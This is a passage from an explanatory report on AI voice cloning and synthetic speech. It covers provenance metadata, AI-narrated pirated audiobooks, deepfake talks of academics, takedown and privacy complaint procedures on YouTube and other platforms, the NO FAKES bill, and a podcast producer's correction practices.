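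The marks would be accurate, but they wouldn't help a listener tell the three apart. They show that a machine made the sound, but not who wrote the words, whether the reading is verbatim or whether anyone agreed to it. An unmarked file may have the same problems. Ula Hedwig's imitation of Bette Midler, for example, would have had no AI watermark, because a human sang it.

A mark can still help Keane find out more. If it identifies the speech service and the service keeps logs, the company can find the account and ask its owner for proof of consent. Only the first of the three could produce Keane's agreement. The company may also have evidence from its own consent checks before cloning. But the investigation depends on the company's cooperation and usually begins after people have heard the audio.

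The file's signed record would need more fields before anyone could answer these questions from the file alone. The table lists those fields, filled in for the producer's version of Keane's essay, and compares them with existing standards, including version 2.2 of the C2PA specification (2025).

| Field | Entry for Keane's episode | Nearest existing field |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the words | Ruth Keane | MP3 tags have a field for the writer of a text, and C2PA files can include a creator's name |
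| Source | The essay's web address, date and hash | C2PA can list a source file as an "ingredient" |
| Changes to the words | Two paragraphs cut, otherwise verbatim | C2PA has general terms such as "edited" and "translated", but none for a verbatim reading |
| Person whose voice it copies | Ruth Keane | No dedicated field in C2PA |
| Permission for the words | One episode, from the author | General fields for copyright and licence terms |
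| Permission for the voice | This text only, for two years | Photo metadata can record a model's release, but C2PA has no equivalent for voices |
| Current status | A web page showing whether permission still applies | No dedicated field in C2PA |

None of these standards has the full set of fields. C2PA lets anyone define extra fields, so a producer could add the missing ones today, but other people's software wouldn't interpret or display them. The Creator Assertions Working Group, which extends the C2PA standard, has a field for whether others may use a file to train AI. That field covers future uses of the recording and doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to the recording itself.

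The same group has a more promising method, which lets a named person add their own signature to a file and state their role in it. If Keane signs the record along with the producer, listeners have evidence from her that she agreed, rather than only the producer's word, although someone still has to confirm that the signature is hers. For a pseudonymous commenter like tidewrack, the producer could publish only the pseudonym and keep the proof of consent private.

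The status field has to be a link. Otherwise, if Keane withdraws permission next year, copies that listeners have already downloaded would still show her consent. The producer should also publish the whole record on the episode's page, where listeners can find it even if a platform has removed it from the file.

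## Impersonation, piracy and how complaints are handled

Provenance records only help if producers fill them in, and people who publish without permission have no reason to. The author usually has to find the audio and complain to the platform. The two most common abuses are pirated audiobooks of an author's real words and fabricated talks that attribute invented words to the author, often in a copy of their voice.

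### Pirated audiobooks

Gizmodo's *John Grisham's New Legal Drama Is a Real Life Fight* describes a pirated reading of John Grisham's *The Widow*, in which a synthetic narrator speaks over 13 hours of generated holiday scenes. The video has 80,000 views but represents fewer lost sales than that, since few people who click on such a video will listen to the end. YouTube told The New York Times that the video was still up because nobody had asked for its removal, and that it doesn't search for copyright violations itself. Grisham replied that the company was "complicit" because it clearly knew what was happening.

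US copyright law generally protects a platform from liability for its users' uploads if the platform removes them after a valid notice. The platform doesn't have to search for infringement, but it can lose that protection if it knows about a specific infringing video and leaves it up. Knowing that piracy is widespread isn't enough, so Grisham's argument is weak as a complaint about YouTube in general but stronger for this one video after a journalist had asked the company about it.

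Nobody knows how many pirated audiobooks there are. Popverse cites a survey in which 35% of American audiobook listeners had used YouTube for audiobooks, up from 27% in 2023, but some of those listeners will have heard authorised recordings or books out of copyright. Books suit pirates because they already have an audience and take many hours to read aloud. According to Plagiarism Today's *Why Audiobooks Are Now a Major Piracy Target* (2026), long videos bring in more than ten times as much revenue as short ones.

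YouTube's automatic copyright system, Content ID, compares the audio and video of each upload with reference files from copyright owners. This works well for copied songs, but a new synthetic reading of a novel differs from the publisher's recording in voice, rhythm and length, so the software has little to match even if every word is the same. beSpacific's *YouTube Is Crawling with Pirated Audiobooks Made Using A.I*, an extract from the Times report, adds that pirates also insert pauses or music, alter the text slightly, or start with unrelated material.

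Plagiarism Today suggests comparing the captions YouTube already generates with a database of books. Suppose the software looks for runs of eight identical words, the pirate has changed one word in 50, and the captions get one word in 20 wrong. If the changes and errors are scattered at random, about 56% of the runs would survive, or (0.98 × 0.95)⁸. A 100,000-word novel would still produce about 56,000 matches, while two unrelated books would share very few. The software couldn't tell whether the reader had permission, so someone would still have to check. The larger obstacle is commercial, because publishers have never had the close relationship with YouTube that record labels have. Some publishers now pay technology companies to get copies taken down, according to Techmeme's *For publishers, pirated audiobooks made with AI on YouTube* (2026).

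### Fabricated talks

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has had hundreds of invented talks published in his name. His office found 43 YouTube channels carrying them, according to the AFP report *US academic John Mearsheimer fights to purge his AI deepfakes*, published in Prothom Alo. In one video, the fake Mearsheimer said in Mandarin that American influence in Asia was weakening. In *John Mearsheimer on His Fake AI Problem* (2026), he wrote that some fakes were good enough to fool people who know him well.

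The count by Mearsheimer's office was incomplete. *A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, describes a Spanish-language network that he hadn't known about, with more than 170,000 subscribers. The voice was robotic and not always the same, so the videos relied heavily on his face and name. Only six of the 15 channels labelled any of their videos as synthetic. Maldita.es also found his likeness in the gallery of the video generator HeyGen, under the name "David".

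The Greek economist and former minister Yanis Varoufakis discovered the first fake video of himself when a colleague congratulated him on a talk. In *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say* (Varoufakis, 2026), he recalls wondering when he had recorded it, until he noticed that the video showed him in his Athens office wearing a shirt that had never left his island home. Hundreds more fakes followed, mixing things he might have said with things he never would. Supporters wrote to ask whether he had really said these things, and opponents circulated the videos as proof of his idiocy.

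Varoufakis sees one hopeful possibility in this, that viewers who can't tell who is speaking might start judging arguments on their merits. That could work when listeners can check the steps of an argument. But much of what an expert offers is testimony, such as what happened in a negotiation or which reports are reliable, and its value depends on who gives it. A fake also misrepresents the expert's opinions, even if its argument is good.

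The best-known case of invented speech in a cloned voice is a phone message that thousands of New Hampshire voters received two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024. In it, a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million, and a phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. A jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025. His fine was for disguising the number the calls came from, not for copying Biden's voice, so it offers little help to an author whose cloned voice appears in an online video.

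### A complaint about copied words

Suppose a novelist finds an AI reading of her book on YouTube. YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request* sets out the procedure:

1. She opens the form in YouTube Studio, the site's control panel for people with channels, or writes by email, fax or post.
2. She describes the book and gives a direct link to every infringing video. She can't ask for the removal of a whole channel.
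3. She states that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised and, under penalty of perjury, that she owns the right or represents the owner. She then signs with her full legal name.
4. She chooses immediate removal or a seven-day delay, which gives the uploader time to act and avoid a copyright strike (a formal penalty against the channel).
5. If she uses YouTube Studio, she can also ask the site to block future copies of the same video.

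According to YouTube's *About copyright removal requests*, software handles requests that are clearly complete and honest, and a trained person reviews the doubtful ones. The law requires prompt removal but doesn't set a number of days. If YouTube asks for more information, the video may stay up until the person who made the request replies.

The uploader can answer with a counter notification, a legal statement that the removal was a mistake or that an exception such as fair use applies. Under US law, the platform then generally restores the video after 10 to 14 business days unless the novelist has started legal action. An uploader who doesn't contest the removal can wait 90 days for the strike to expire, according to YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*.

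Blocking future copies helps against repeat uploads of the same file, but it may do little against a new reading generated in another voice, for the same reason that Content ID missed the first one.

### A complaint about a copied voice

If Ruth Keane finds a channel where a clone of her voice gives a talk she never gave, she needs a different form, because she doesn't own the copyright in someone else's words. On YouTube's *Submit a Privacy Complaint against AI-generated or other synthetic or altered content*, she gives her legal name, the video's address and the times when the voice appears. She also has to explain how the content was altered or generated, and how to tell her apart from anyone else in it. A link to a genuine recording of her voice would help.

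YouTube then considers whether the content is synthetic and realistic, whether viewers were told, and whether other people could identify her. Parody, satire and public interest count in the uploader's favour, but it helps the complainant if a well-known person appears to endorse a product or candidate. YouTube may give the uploader time to edit or remove the video before it decides.

The form accepts up to five entries, so 200 fakes would take at least 40 forms. Complainants can report a whole channel only if its name, description or profile picture uses their identity. Mearsheimer's office therefore had to request the removal of each video separately, which took a dedicated employee. After months of effort by his office, YouTube closed 41 of the 43 channels, while new ones appeared under names such as "Jhon Mearsheimer". Varoufakis waited a week or more for some removals, saw the fakes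 return immediately and gave up within days.

Complainants should save a copy of the video before complaining. Maldita.es found that some channels had replaced their Mearsheimer talks with scenes of village life in Pakistan, keeping the same web addresses and view counts.

YouTube also offers likeness detection, a tool that searches new uploads for a person's face. By May 2026 it was open to channel owners aged 18 and over in the countries where it was available, according to Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*. To enrol, they provide government identification and a short video of their face. The tool scans each new upload once and doesn't search older videos. Since August, people have also been able to file likeness claims, which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute a claim on one of four grounds:

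- the person gave explicit consent
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest
- nobody made or altered the content with AI
- the claimed content doesn't appear in the video

A label isn't a defence, but a signed consent form is evidence for the first ground.

The tool is less useful against audio. In September, YouTube added voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On 4 December, it began introducing a search for imitations of singing voices, but only for participating artists (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). Keane shouldn't rely on either to find a clone that talks over a still picture.

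### Spotify, TikTok and podcast hosts

Spotify and TikTok also take copyright complaints through forms, but their impersonation rules differ. In September 2025, Spotify announced that music on its service could imitate an artist's voice only with the artist's permission. Its general rules also forbid posing as someone else to deceive, which is more relevant to a fabricated talk.

TikTok's guidelines from the same month give more protection to people who aren't famous. They forbid AI content that uses a private adult's likeness without permission, even if it is labeled, while for public figures they mainly forbid misleading uses such as false endorsements. Both companies revise their rules often, so a complainant should read the current version.

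A complaint about a podcast also needs to go to the company that hosts it, which is usually separate from the app. Most podcast apps get their episodes from a feed stored by that company, so if Spotify removes an episode and the hosting company doesn't, listeners can still get it through other apps.

A court order is much slower than any of these forms, as Kenjiro Tsuda's case against TikTok showed.

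### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill would give Americans a federal right over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. Donaldson (2026) explains in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the right would belong to every individual, famous or not.

Under the version introduced in 2025, a person would send the platform a notice identifying themselves and the copy. The platform would have to take the copy down as soon as technically and practically feasible. Many platforms would also have to use digital fingerprints to remove other uploads of the same material. A platform that followed the procedure would avoid liability, and anyone who knowingly sent a false notice would owe damages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended bill on 18 June 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

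The vote was unanimous, but three Republican senators raised free speech concerns and a Democrat, Alex Padilla, commented on the duties the bill would place on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. One of the three, Ted Cruz, blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported. It had not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

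The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, oppose the bill. Critics warn of a "heckler's veto", in which someone who dislikes content can get it removed by complaining. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* quotes NetChoice's Amy Bos on a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material, and puts the maximum penalty at $750,000.

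Platforms have a financial incentive to remove an episode when someone complains. If hosting the episode is worth $10 to a platform and wrongly refusing a complaint costs it $750,000, keeping the episode up makes financial sense only if the chance that the complaint is valid is below one in 75,000. A typical penalty would be much smaller, but even at $5,000 the threshold is only one in 500. Few platforms could be that sure a complaint was invalid if they had never heard the voice before.

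The 2025 version of the bill exempted satire, parody, criticism and news, but satire is still at risk because a platform that removes a joke by mistake loses almost nothing. Quotation is at risk too. If a critic plays 20 seconds of a fabricated Mearsheimer talk to show that it is fake, fingerprinting software could match the excerpt and remove the correction along with the fake. Reading out Mearsheimer's real words in an unrelated stock voice shouldn't fall under the bill, because it doesn't copy his voice.

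False claims are the hardest problem. A politician embarrassed by a genuine recording could call it a clone, and neither listeners nor detection software can reliably tell whether it is one. Damages for knowingly false notices would deter some liars, but they don't help when the complainant makes an honest mistake, such as taking a soundalike for a clone.

These objections are good reasons to give uploaders a quick way to appeal and to have a person check fingerprint matches against the exemptions, but weaker reasons to have no federal procedure at all. Mearsheimer's experience shows what happens when a platform writes its own procedure, even for someone with a university office to help him.

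### Why a private commenter does worse

Tidewrack, the forum commenter, has fewer resources than Grisham or Mearsheimer at every stage of a complaint, starting with finding the copy. Bestselling authors have publishers, fans and sometimes paid searchers to look out for piracy, but tidewrack has nobody, and even Mearsheimer's office missed a network of 15 channels. Text matching would detect a copied comment, since by the earlier assumptions 40 words would produce about 19 matching runs of eight words, but nobody would put tidewrack's comments in the database. Content ID is open only to owners of a substantial body of work, according to Recording Law's *How to File a DMCA Takedown on YouTube (2026 Guide)*.

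A copyright complaint about the copied words may also reveal tidewrack's identity. YouTube may give the uploader the claimant's legal name and email address, and it normally displays the copyright owner's name in place of the removed video. People who already have a lawyer or other representative can have them file instead. A privacy complaint is safer because YouTube doesn't give the uploader the complainant's name, but it applies only if the audio uses tidewrack's voice or other identifying details, not if a stock voice reads the comment.

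If the audio does use a clone, YouTube requires that people other than tidewrack be able to recognise tidewrack, and a first name without context probably isn't enough. Perhaps two hundred people know tidewrack's voice, compared with the millions who know Mearsheimer's face, and those two hundred may not know the username.

A counter notification would probably end a copyright complaint. Tidewrack would have about two weeks to start legal action, and in the United States an author normally has to register the copyright in an American work before suing. The original removal request doesn't require registration, so many people learn of this rule only when they are about to lose. The Copyright Office offers a discount for registering up to 50 short online texts together, but each text needs at least 50 words, which excludes many comments. Its small claims board is cheaper than a court and accepts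 claims while a registration application is pending, but the uploader can refuse to take part.

Winning might not be worth much either. Under US law, someone who registers a copyright only after the copying began usually can't claim fixed sums and has to prove a financial loss. Tidewrack has lost no sales, and the voice has no market price. Even a published novelist may receive little. Plagiarism Today mentions one in China who won 25,000 yuan (about $3,700) from a streamer who had read the novel aloud.

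Private people do have some advantages. Pirates rarely want their work, so there may be only one copy to remove. It is also harder to argue that the public has an interest in hearing an imitation of an unknown person. But most commenters can get a problem fixed only if the producer answers their email.

### What the producer should have ready

The forum podcast can prepare for complaints before the first episode:

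- **A contact.** The narrator gives a short email address at the end of each episode, and the same address appears in the description. Two people read the inbox, so that a holiday doesn't delay a removal.
- **A deadline.** The producer promises to answer within one day and to remove a complainant's own words or voice within two, then checks the details afterwards. A message from the complainant's forum account is enough proof for a comment.
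- **A block list.** It contains usernames, web addresses and cloned voices that the producer must not use. The software checks it immediately before publication, at a step that every feed and video channel has to pass through.
- **Corrections in the audio.** The producer replaces the faulty file and also reads the correction at the start of the next episode, because people who have already downloaded the old file may never hear the new one.
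- **A record of copies.** For each episode, the producer notes every feed, platform and clip, with its address and the date it went up.

The deadline should apply only when people ask the producer to remove what they wrote themselves. The podcast loses little by granting those requests, but if anyone could have anything removed, people could silence others by complaining. Suppose Dana Orr, the baker whom tidewrack quoted, asks the producer to delete the whole exchange. The producer should check the quotation against the newspaper interview and correct any mistake, but can keep an accurate quotation along with tidewrack's reply.

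The block list should also fail safely, unlike the Nonlinear Library's opt-out list. If the podcast's software can't find or read the list, it should publish nothing until somebody fixes the problem.

A correction has to name the mistake, since "we have updated last week's episode" tells listeners nothing. If the podcast had credited tidewrack with Orr's prediction, the narrator could say:

> Last week we said that tidewrack expected half the town's shops to be gone by Christmas. Dana Orr, a local baker, made that prediction, and tidewrack was disagreeing with her. We're sorry for the mistake.

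This takes about 13 seconds. The producer then replaces the episode at each address in the record of copies, including any clip that contains the error. If other people have reposted the episode, the producer asks them to replace it too and gives tidewrack a list of the copies that are still online.
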